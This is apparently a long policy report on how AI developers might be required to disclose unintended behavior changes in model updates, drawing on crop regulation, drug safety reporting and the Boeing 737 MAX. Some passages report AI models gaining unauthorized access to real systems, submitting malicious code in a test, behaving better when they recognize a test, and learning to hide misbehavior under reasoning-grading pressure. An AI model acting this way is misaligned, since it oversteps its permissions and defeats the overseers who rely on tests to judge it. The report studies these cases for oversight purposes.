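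Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A more consistent grader would help much less, because the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the random variation in Kaplan's comparisons of self-interested behavior. This doesn't answer Fiedler's objection, which is about biased graders rather than inconsistent ones. For the medical questions, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 2.7 points with 1,000 separate prompts per version and 1.2 points with 5,000. If the developer had published the 2.7-point figure, readers would have known that "no significant difference" didn't rule out a smaller change.

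Where Kaplan found no drift, the paper states how much drift could still be hidden. For example, a model whose training was 75% harmful stayed within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice when it could reason, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning switched off. A claim of no change therefore applies only to the settings the developer tested. Kaplan also acknowledges not fixing the 5-point margin for "no effect" before taking the measurements. A developer under a disclosure duty should have to fix its margin first, or it could pick one just wide enough to pass.

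### Did the update cause it?

If the developer had counted refusals among real users before and after the release, the rise might have come from a change in what users asked. A news story about overdoses, for example, could lead more people to ask questions that either version would refuse. Giving both versions the same prompts rules out this explanation.

The two versions also need to run under the same conditions. Kaplan found that the scores of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is twice the rise in medical refusals. If everything except the version is the same, the developer can attribute a difference to the update as a whole.

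Identifying which part of the update caused the change is harder. The refusal rate of Kaplan's Llama model on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. A researcher who compared a model trained on harmful advice with only the original model would therefore have blamed the harmful advice for an effect that harmless training also produces. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo training for this reason, along with testing versions saved partway through training to find when a change first appeared.

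Developers shouldn't need evidence of what caused a problem before reporting it, though they need that evidence to fix it. Someone whose medical question goes unanswered is affected the same way whether the new training data or a change in the reward signal caused it.

### How regulators assess modified crops

European regulators of genetically modified crops have long faced a similar problem. A gene added to protect maize from insects might also change the plant's vitamin or fat content. But ordinary maize varieties also differ from one another, so regulators can't investigate every difference.

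The European Food Safety Authority compares a genetically modified crop with a conventional one that has a history of safe use. Its 2011 guidance requires two statistical tests. A difference test compares the modified plant with a very close unmodified relative, and an equivalence test compares it with a range of commercial varieties. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) reports that EU rules require at least six of these commercial varieties and eight trial sites.

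*A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (2011) describes the method. Statisticians use the natural variation among the reference varieties to calculate equivalence limits for each substance in the plant. They then put the modified plant into one of four categories:

- equivalent, if its whole confidence interval is inside the limits
- more likely equivalent than not, if the estimate is inside but the interval extends beyond the limits
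- more likely non-equivalent than not, if the estimate is outside but the interval overlaps the limits
- non-equivalent, if the whole interval is outside

In the paper's example, a modified maize differed significantly from its close relative in 23 of 53 substances, but 44 of the 53 were equivalent to the reference varieties, including 20 of the 23 that differed. Niacin, a B vitamin, was a reason for concern. Its level was 13% lower than in the close relative and 24% lower than the average for the reference varieties, which put it in the third category. Palmitic acid, a fat, was also in that category, but its level was unusually high in the unmodified relative too, so the modification was probably not responsible.

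EFSA still works this way. *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MON 89034 × NK603*, published in October 2026, reports that EFSA tested 66 substances in a maize with four combined modifications. The modified maize showed 35 significant differences from its relative, or 39 when farmers had sprayed it with the herbicides it was designed to withstand. All of these fell into the two better categories, and EFSA decided that none needed further safety assessment. But *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS‐40278‐9* reports 34 differences in another maize without this spraying, and one of them, in stearic acid, fell into the third category.

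The four categories would work well for AI updates because they give developers a way to report inconclusive evidence. With 5,000 separate prompts per version and a 2-point margin, the rise in medical refusals would count as "more likely equivalent than not".

Kleter and colleagues reviewed EFSA's decisions from 2017 to 2021 and concluded that regulators could drop the difference test and the close relative, because most of the differences were within natural variation. That may be sensible for maize, which buyers generally treat as interchangeable, but it would be a mistake for AI models. A downstream developer builds its product around one particular model and can be harmed by a change that leaves the model well within the normal range for chatbots.

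### What counts as natural variation for a model?

An AI developer can use the model's previous version as the close relative for comparison, but it is much less clear what should replace the reference varieties.

One candidate is the variation in a single model's answers when a tester repeats a question or changes the sampling settings. Richter and colleagues used this for their strictest tolerance. It is easy to measure, but it is closer to measurement noise than to the variation among maize varieties, and nearly any real retraining would exceed it. They also tried the variation caused by a change in prompting, which gives a looser standard.

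Training the same model several times with different random starting points would be a better comparison, because it shows how much behavior varies when the developer's choices stay the same. Kaplan did this with small models and found that pairs of training runs agreed within their margins of error. Few companies would repeat the full training of a large model just to measure this, though they might repeat a short round of fine-tuning.

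A developer could also base the limits on its own earlier releases. But a company whose models had always been erratic would then get wide limits, and each bad release would widen them for the next.

Models from other companies are the closest match to commercial maize varieties. Comparing an updated model with them could reveal a problem that a comparison with its previous version would miss. If GPT-4o was already too sycophantic before the April 2025 update, as Sam Altman's comments suggested, it was like the maize with too much palmitic acid, and only a comparison with other models would have shown that the baseline was poor. But chatbots differ enormously. If competitors refused between 1% and 12% of ordinary medical questions, a developer could triple its refusals from 4% to 12% and still be within the range. Competing chatbots also lack a long history of safe use.

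Some behaviors may not vary among the reference models. EFSA leaves a substance uncategorized when there is no such variation, as it did for three of the 66 substances in the October 2026 assessment. For AI, the behaviors that don't vary could be among the most important. If no respectable chatbot ever encourages suicide, a developer can't use natural variation to decide how much of an increase is acceptable.

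The statisticians who designed the crop method warn that their limits describe natural variation and are not safety limits. AI regulators should therefore use variation within and between models as context, and set margins according to the consequences of a change. Medicine has a precedent for fixed margins. The measured effects of an alternative formulation on the body must be within a factor of 1.25 of the reference drug's.

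The harm from a rise in refusals depends on its size, how many questions people ask, and what they ask about. A rise from 4.0% to 5.5% is only 1.5 points, but it means 38% more refusals. If people ask the chatbot 10 million medical questions a week, it will refuse 150,000 more of them. Someone should also read the 100 prompts that only the new version refused. The change is mostly a nuisance if they are about ibuprofen, but even a much smaller rise would be serious if many are about the symptoms of an overdose. Questions about emergencies therefore need a tighter margin than 2 points.

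### A graded standard

The evidence required should depend on what the developer plans to say and who will hear it. A private warning that turns out to be wrong does little harm beyond prompting a second test. A mistaken public finding can mislead customers and unfairly damage a product. Wrongly assuring people that nothing changed may be the worst error, because users and downstream developers will stop looking for changes.

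Weak evidence should be enough for a confidential alert. A z-score above 1.5 or below -1.5, a credible complaint, or one verified case of severe behavior would suffice. The test with 1,000 prompts would qualify, and the unease of GPT-4o's testers in April 2025 might too. If a developer tested 200 behaviors and none had changed, about 27 would still cross the z-score threshold by chance, so recipients should treat an alert as a list of leads. The developer would then have to retest the flagged behaviors with more prompts by a set date.

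A difference should count as a public finding only if it remains statistically significant after correction for the number of behaviors tested, or appears again on fresh prompts. The developer should have run both versions under the same conditions and had people check the AI grader's scores on replies from each. It should publish the estimate with its likely range. The result from 5,000 separate prompts per version would not be enough by itself, but it would be if the difference appeared again on fresh prompts. The same standard should apply to improvements the developer wants to advertise.

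A claim of no material change should require an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance, for every behavior and major subject the claim covers. The claim should name the settings tested, including whether reasoning was on. For rare behaviors, the developer should give the upper bound instead. If the evidence supports neither a change nor equivalence, the developer should say that it can't tell and state the smallest change its test would reliably have detected.

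A developer that passes the equivalence test may still be unable to say that nothing changed. With the same 5,000 prompts for both versions, the accurate statement would be that refusals of ordinary medical questions rose by 1.1 to 1.9 points, which is within the 2-point margin.

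## What a report should contain and who should receive it

After confirming an off-target change, a developer has to describe it in a form other people can use. Drug companies must do the same for side effects. US regulators require them to tabulate every medical problem patients had during a trial, and to maintain a label that warns doctors about the most important risks.

### Adverse event tables

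Companies must post the results of many drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The rules in eCFR require three tables of adverse events:

- all serious events, such as those that put a patient in the hospital
- all other events that affected more than 5% of patients in any arm of the trial (an arm is a group that gets the same treatment)
- deaths from any cause

Each table gives the number of patients affected and the number at risk in each arm. The company must also state how long it collected reports of adverse events and whether it looked for them systematically.

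An event belongs in the tables "whether or not considered related" to the trial, according to eCFR's *What definitions apply to this part?* Even a hospitalization after a fall counts. A doctor treating one patient often can't tell whether the drug caused the fall by making the patient dizzy. But if 40 of 1,000 patients on the drug were hospitalized after falls, compared with 15 of 1,000 on a placebo, readers can see the difference whatever the company believes about the cause.

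The 5% threshold is cruder because it applies to how common an event is. A minor side effect that rises from 1% to 4% stays out of the tables, while one that affects 10% of both arms of the trial goes in. A report on a model update should instead set its threshold by the size of the change.

Companies testing a new drug must also alert the FDA within 15 days to a serious and unexpected reaction, but only if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it (eCFR). The FDA (2010) explained that companies may have been reporting too many events that the drug probably hadn't caused, which made real dangers harder to spot. The full tables can include such events because readers can compare how often they occurred in each arm of the trial.

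#### What journal articles leave out

Many trials also appear in medical journals, where the authors have more freedom to choose what to include. Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, took a random sample of 300 trials with at least one serious adverse event in the registry. They found no article at all for 78 of them, and could compare the registry with an article for 202:

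- 30 articles didn't mention serious events or said there were none, although the registry listed more than 100 for six of those trials.
- 33 articles didn't give the total for each group of patients.
- 139 articles gave totals, but 44 of these disagreed with the registry. The registry had the higher number in 31 of the 44.

Only 33 of the 300 trials had an article that matched the registry's numbers and described the types of event.

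Other comparisons had similar results. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* found complete counts of serious events by arm in 99% of registry entries and 63% of articles. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, 14 of 45 articles omitted at least one serious event that was in the registry. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found at least one inconsistency in 43 of 45 articles. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* reviewed 11 studies that compared counts of adverse events, and all 11 found more in the unpublished sources.

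Tang and colleagues say they don't know whether the registry's numbers or the article's are right, and sometimes the article had the higher number. But the registry requires a count of harms in every trial arm, so a company can't leave harms out just because they don't fit its account. A developer's blog post about a new model is more like a journal article, and a disclosure duty should require something more like a registry entry.

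The registry is too slow to copy in other ways. Companies normally have a year after a trial's main data collection ends to submit results, and in the sample the median wait for serious events to appear was 22 months. (For journal articles it was 72.)

### Changing a drug label quickly

Drug labels can change much faster. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts changes to an approved drug into three tiers. Major changes need the FDA's approval first, moderate ones usually need 30 days' notice, and minor ones go into an annual report. Most changes to a label's wording count as major, including weakening a warning. But a company that learns of a new risk can generally add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its application, before the agency reviews it.

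The company needs only "reasonable" evidence that the drug causes the harm. When the FDA clarified this rule, some commenters wanted to let companies warn on weaker evidence. The agency refused, arguing in *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) that too many warnings can discourage people from using a drug they need or distract them from more important risks. AI developers could cause the same problem by listing one dangerous behavior change among 200 small ones.

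The FDA can also force a company to change a label. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. They then have up to 30 days to discuss it, the FDA has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. A company that resists at every step can take 90 days, even without an extension or appeal. The model that OpenAI put behind its "chat-latest" name in August 2026 was gone after 62 days. For AI updates, the useful part of this system is the provision that lets a company warn people before the wording is settled.

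The FDA can also require a warning about lost effectiveness if the loss creates a serious risk. One of its examples is a drug interaction that weakens a medicine meant to prevent heart problems. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's refusal to answer a question about an overdose can be a safety problem, even though it looks cautious.

### A report on a model update

A model report could combine the two formats. It would open with a short warning, as a label does, and then give results for both versions of the model in fixed fields. The developer would attach the results for every behavior it tested, including those that barely changed, so that readers wouldn't have to trust its choice of which results to report.

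Take the retrained chatbot from the previous section, and suppose that 400 of its 5,000 medical test questions were about overdoses. The report might look like this, with invented figures and 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | The new version refuses more questions about overdoses. Health apps should test it before switching. |
| Versions | March version, compared with the January version, which was also the last to have a full report. Same system prompt and reasoning setting for both. |
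| Target effect | Help with making poisons fell from 9.0% to 2.0% of 1,000 harmful requests (down 5.3 to 8.7 points). |
| Search | Regression suite of 200 behaviors; replay of 50,000 recent conversations; open-ended comparison of answers. |
| Harmful changes above the threshold | Refusals of overdose questions rose from 2.0% to 8.0% of 400 (up 3.5 to 8.5 points; threshold 1 point). |
| Beneficial changes above the threshold | Help with making explosives fell from 5.0% to 2.6% of 1,000 harmful requests (down 1.3 to 3.5 points; threshold 2 points). |
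| Related change below the threshold | Refusals of all medical questions rose from 4.0% to 5.5% of 5,000 (up 1.1 to 1.9 points; threshold 2 points). |
| Strength of evidence | All these changes are significant after correction for 200 tests. People checked the AI grader's marks on a sample of replies from each version. |
| Suspected cause | New training examples that refuse questions containing phrases like "how much is dangerous". Not yet confirmed. |
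| Affected users | Everyone on the March version. About 150,000 more refusals a week, 48,000 of them about overdoses, if the test questions reflect real use. |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, uploaded images, conversations longer than ten turns, downstream developers' own system prompts. |
| Next step | Corrected version due in April. The January version stays available until July. |

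The developer could have reported no material change by using the average for all medical questions. The overdose questions made up 8% of the test but accounted for about a third of the net increase in refusals. An average can hide a change like this, and the adverse event tables group events by organ system for a similar reason.

The suspected cause would be easier to report than the number of affected users, because it can be a guess as long as the developer labels it as one. The estimate of affected users depends on how well the test matches real use, and it can hide differences between groups. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its safety overview. An average over all users would understate how often the model refuses those users' requests.

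Reports should be required to list what the developer didn't test, because that is the information developers are least likely to volunteer. The operator of a health app with Spanish-speaking patients would learn from the specimen report that nobody had checked the new version in Spanish.

### What system cards already report

Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares the new models with the one they replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share that violated them tripled. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so violations would be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI called the result a statistically significant regression,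 but said it had seen no such increase in violations in tests with real users and would investigate the discrepancy.

That is a good disclosure of a harmful change, but the same document has gaps. It reports improved health scores compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI had updated that model in May and June, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the August update.

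OpenAI also says the new model is comparable to the old one in most categories of forbidden content, meaning it found no statistically significant difference. On extremism, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% to 90.6%. OpenAI's table gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the drop is noise. The contents page has no heading for over-refusal.

Anthropic also discloses regressions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gives undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Without web access, it declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic warns customers that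 Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests, a side effect it has chosen to accept.

Here too, whether the new model behaves worse depends on which model a customer used before. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaves slightly more than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The document is also more than 200 pages long. The summary at the front helps, but a company that sells a homework app would still have to work out which findings affect its product.

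In its October 2026 documents on Gemini 4 Argon, Google gave both the favorable and the unfavorable figures for the accidental penalty on written reasoning, though only for a run that wasn't part of a production model. Google was less forthcoming about Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's growing use of tables, which outside researchers had to discover themselves.

Release notes are less informative than system cards. On August 6, OpenAI published the self-harm result and also moved "chat-latest" to a new model, but gave downstream developers only its usual uninformative changelog note. A start-up with a mental-health app, which had more reason than most to know about the regression, would have had to find it in a separate document.

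### Reporting against a published specification

A system card usually covers whatever its developer chose to test. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity, proposes basing the tests on the developer's own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a specification of how their models should behave. Chan's post *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that the public can't rely on such a document without evidence that the models follow it.

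Developers would do four things under this proposal:

- test every behavior in the specification and publish the results in the system card, or explain why they didn't test it
- keep publishing results after release
- describe significant violations, including how serious they were and what the developer changed afterward, and collect these accounts in one place
- explain how they make models follow the specification, for example by naming an employee responsible for it

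Requiring a test or an explanation for every behavior listed in a developer's specification would help with off-target changes because the specification records what the developer wants before any particular update. In April 2025, this rule would have exposed OpenAI's missing sycophancy test. Chan found a similar gap in the more recent system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's specification requires models to stay within an agreed scope when they act for a user, but the card doesn't clearly include a test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

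Chan acknowledges several limits. Outsiders would struggle to check the results, and different companies' scores might not be comparable. It isn't clear what a score of 95% means, or whether 98% is meaningfully better. A low score might only show that a behavior is hard to instill. The most informative details, such as how a developer creates its training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Developers might also respond by making their specifications vaguer or dropping promises they expect to break.

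Adherence scores can also miss changes caused by an update. A model could follow its specification 95% of the time both before and after an update but violate it in different situations. Many side effects, such as using tables much more often, don't violate the specification at all. Adherence scores would therefore be useful in a report on an update, but they can't replace a comparison between versions.

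### Who should be told, and when

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different groups. Governments would receive the most, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other AI developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute their own reports to receive any. Reports shared outside government could leave out the company's name to protect its reputation.

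This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, the scheme's main concern, but less sense for ordinary side effects. A start-up that builds on someone else's model may have nothing to contribute, and it gains nothing from hearing that an unnamed chatbot now refuses questions about overdoses. Reports on side effects have to name the model and reach the people who use it, much as carmakers must inform vehicle users about software updates.

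| Recipient | What it can do | When it should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ask for more tests, compare companies, require a warning | As soon as there is a credible sign of serious harm; otherwise at release |
| Downstream developers | Rerun their own tests, keep the old version, change their prompts | Two weeks before a planned update; immediately if the change emerges later |
| Outside researchers | Repeat the tests and look for what the developer missed | At release, with access to both versions |
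| Public | Double-check certain answers or use another source | At release, inside the product |

Downstream developers would benefit most from early notice. Google already gives two weeks' warning for its "latest" names, so that much notice is realistic for planned updates, though an urgent safety fix shouldn't have to wait. Developers also need results for the version they buy. Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. A company that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface supplies its own prompt, so its product might still have the problem. Anthropic found a similar difference with Claude Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the interface without a system prompt.

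Most people can't do much with a confidence interval. In the specimen case, someone who asks about an overdose needs one sentence saying that the chatbot may refuse to answer and that they should call a poison control center or an ambulance. Researchers need far more, including the test questions and the rules for grading answers.

#### What can stay confidential

Trial sponsors may remove trade secrets from the study plan they post on ClinicalTrials.gov, but eCFR mentions no such exception for the adverse event tables. A developer could likewise keep its training data and reward signals secret but disclose the resulting changes in behavior. It could describe the suspected cause of each change in general terms to the public and in detail to the regulator. People's conversations should also stay private, so developers would have to publish rewritten or invented examples.

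Early suspicions can be confidential too. The FDA doesn't publish its first letter about a label change that concerns only one company's product, but it does publish the new label and any order it has to issue. An AI regulator could likewise keep an alert private while the developer retests, and publish the result if the change turns out to be real.

Security is harder, because an accurate report can help an attacker. In the specimen, the new version still helps with 2% of requests about poisons. That figure is fairly harmless by itself, but the developer should give the 20 requests that worked only to the regulator and to vetted researchers who can keep them secure. Chan warns that even a list of what a developer monitors could help people evade its filters.

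If an update accidentally weakens a safeguard, the developer should tell the regulator immediately but can reasonably wait to publish until it has fixed the problem. If the fix takes longer than a set limit, perhaps 30 days, the developer should have to at least announce that the safeguard is unreliable. Otherwise a school that chose the model for its safeguards could go on trusting them until the fix is finished.

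## How developers could game the duty, and how to check them

Under a disclosure duty, developers would mostly be reporting on products they want to sell, so some would look for ways to comply formally while telling customers little. Companies in other industries have used many of the tactics below, and AI developers could use several of them without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Not testing so as not to know

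The easiest way for a developer to avoid reporting a side effect is not to look for it. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, allows companies to do the same. A company must inform the EPA "immediately" (within 30 days, as the EPA interprets it) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. But section 8(e) doesn't require anyone to test a chemical, so a company that tests nothing has little to report, however dangerous its chemicals are. The EPA notes in *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* that nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests behind most reports.

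Companies that did run tests sometimes held back the results. Under the EPA's 1991 *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program*, a company could agree to search its own files for studies it should have submitted and pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study that concerned effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies, which had turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. For comparison, the EPA received 25,222 initial notices of all kinds between 1977 and December 2025, including those from the audit.

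The cap on penalties was clever because a company with only animal studies reached it at the 167th study and could hand over the rest without further penalty. But the program relied on companies to search honestly. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

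Pesticide law makes it harder for companies to avoid learning about harms. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company generally has to submit a set of studies before it can sell a pesticide. Section 6(a)(2) then requires it to report any further factual information about unreasonable adverse effects. To limit evasion, the EPA's rules require a company that stops a study early to tell the agency that it stopped and why, if the results would have been reportable. The company must also report some cases in which a pesticide failed to work.

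Companies have broken this rule too. DuPont's weedkiller Imprelis damaged or killed thousands of trees near treated lawns. In 2014 the company agreed to pay about $1.85 million to settle claims, including that it had failed 18 times to submit required reports.

An AI rule should follow the pesticide model, with a minimum set of tests, a duty to report anything else the developer learns, and a log of tests it started and abandoned. It would also help if developers expected an outsider to look at their records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found a fourth incident in transcripts it had missed. Anthropic discovered the omission while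 assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had avoided looking, but it might not have noticed the omission without METR's request.

### Splitting an update

A developer could split a large change into several updates that each fall below the reporting threshold. Banking rules forbid this for changes to risk models. Splitting has also been a problem in environmental law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the US energy regulator had wrongly reviewed one of four connected gas pipeline upgrades separately, which left their combined effects out of the analysis.

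Splitting an update into smaller ones also makes changes harder to detect. In the medical chatbot example, a test with 5,000 separate prompts per version could reliably detect a change of about 1.2 percentage points. Four updates that each raised refusals by 0.5 points would probably all pass as "no significant difference", even though together they would raise refusals by 2 points.

Comparing each update with the last version that had a full report mostly solves the problem of changes split across several updates, whether or not the developer split them on purpose. A developer could also do the opposite and bundle changes, releasing one that makes the model worse at chemistry together with one that makes it better at history, so that the average score stays the same. Requiring results for each subject would expose that.

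### Choosing a flattering baseline

A developer could make an update look better by choosing which earlier version to compare it with. Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of medical questions in January, 9% in March and 6% in May. In May the developer can truthfully announce that refusals have fallen by a third since March, although customers upgrading from the January version would see them rise by half. The developer could also handicap the older model in the comparison, for instance by giving it less time to reason.

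If the rules fix the baselines and require the same settings for both versions, developers have little room to skew the comparison. But nobody can check it if the old version is gone. Developers should have to keep each version's weights, system prompt, filters and serving settings for a set period. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so keeping weights is evidently practical.

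An inspector also needs to know that the version being tested is the one customers use. Chan suggests that developers could eventually use hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running a model produces a signed record that outsiders can check. Attestation could prove that the live system prompt matches the published one, though it might slow the system down.

### Calling a side effect intended

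If a duty covers only unintended changes, a developer can escape it by claiming afterward that it intended them, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. For example, the developer could describe a model that has become curt as "more concise", or one that refuses more questions as "more careful".

Before training a new version, the developer should have to write down which behaviors it expects to change, in which direction and by roughly how much. Any other change would count as off-target. A vague aim such as "a better experience" would not exempt any change, because it names no behavior. The developer should have to report large changes even if it intended them, because an intended change can still break a customer's product.

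#### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can describe a change accurately at first and then let the description go out of date, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which made the plane handle differently when its nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, so it had a reason to play down anything new.

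The table draws on a House committee's 2020 investigation and Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. The "training group" is the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided what pilots had to learn.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What Boeing told others |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. | It did not share this result with the FAA. |
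| 2013 | Staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. | They planned to describe it externally as an addition to an existing system. |
| 2015 | MCAS was meant for a rare high-speed maneuver. | Boeing told the training group so. |
| March 2016 | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. | It asked the training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without mentioning the extension. |
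| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. | He did not correct what the group had heard. |

The training group's final report, in July 2017, didn't mention MCAS, and neither did most pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, two planes crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

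According to the Justice Department, Boeing disclosed the extension to the FAA staff who checked whether the plane was airworthy, but not to those who set pilot training requirements. An AI developer could similarly tell a regulator about a change but leave it out of the notice to downstream developers.

In December 2020, Congress required makers of large passenger planes to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including:

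- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the plane's flight path without a command from the crew
- any bad handling that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- new findings or design changes that would materially alter what the maker has already disclosed

The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe such automatic systems. A maker that knowingly violates the disclosure duty can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

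Developers sometimes use a system prompt to cover a model's fault, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, and customers who supply their own prompt need to know about the fault. If a developer modifies an update after reporting on it, even during the final week of testing, the earlier report should no longer count.

### Choosing tests after seeing the results

A developer that runs 200 tests could publish only the 30 most flattering results. It could also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that before Meta released Llama 4, it had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average, just by luck.

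Developers could register their tests, grading rules and margins before they have a finished model, so that they can't adjust them to suit its results. They may not want to reveal the questions in advance, since the answers could then end up in training data. Instead, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full test file. Changing even one word of the file would change the code, so an inspector who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original.

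A hash proves that the test file existed on a certain date, but the developer could already have run the tests in private and dropped the embarrassing ones. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the registered list with the developer's logs of everything it ran, and add some questions of their own.

### Burying important changes

A developer can disclose a serious change in a long report and still expect few people to notice. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* runs to 186 pages, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most press coverage was about Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in Section 4, which says that filters against biological and chemical weapons were off for eleven months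 in the contractor chats. Section 5.2 describes training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Baker and colleagues found that such pressure can teach a model to hide its misbehavior.

A busy reader may miss these facts in Section 5, much as if Anthropic had hidden them on purpose. There is no reason to think it did, since it published them and a long report has to put some facts in later sections.

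A rule could require the summary to list changes in order of likely harm, and treat leaving out a severe change as misleading, even if the change appears later in the document. Developers should also publish the results as a data file that anyone can sort. Customers can already ask a language model to search a long document for changes that affect them, so burying a change there is less effective than it used to be. Such a search works only if the document gives comparable figures for both versions.

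### Redacting too much

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a stated reason is the real one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

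Redaction can also change how close a company seems to be to a threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched the central estimate but left out the company's uncertainty, which mattered most to anyone trying to judge whether it had reached 2.

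As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A disclosure duty could require such a table for every redacted report.

The Toxic Substances Control Act's section on confidential information, in the U.S. Code (2023), lets companies protect trade secrets but generally not the results of health and safety studies. A company that claims confidentiality must also give the EPA a version of its submission that the agency can publish. This supports letting AI developers redact their training methods but generally not the resulting changes in behavior.

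### Models that recognize tests

Even an honest developer can publish misleading results if its model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations when it takes them to be real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. The old version suspects 20% of the tests and the new one suspects 80%. The measured rates of misbehavior are then

old: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

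new: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The developer would report that misbehavior had fallen by two-thirds. Users, whose requests are real, might see no improvement at all.

Test recognition may already affect comparisons between versions. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognize tests more often than it believes.

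A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to real systems. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

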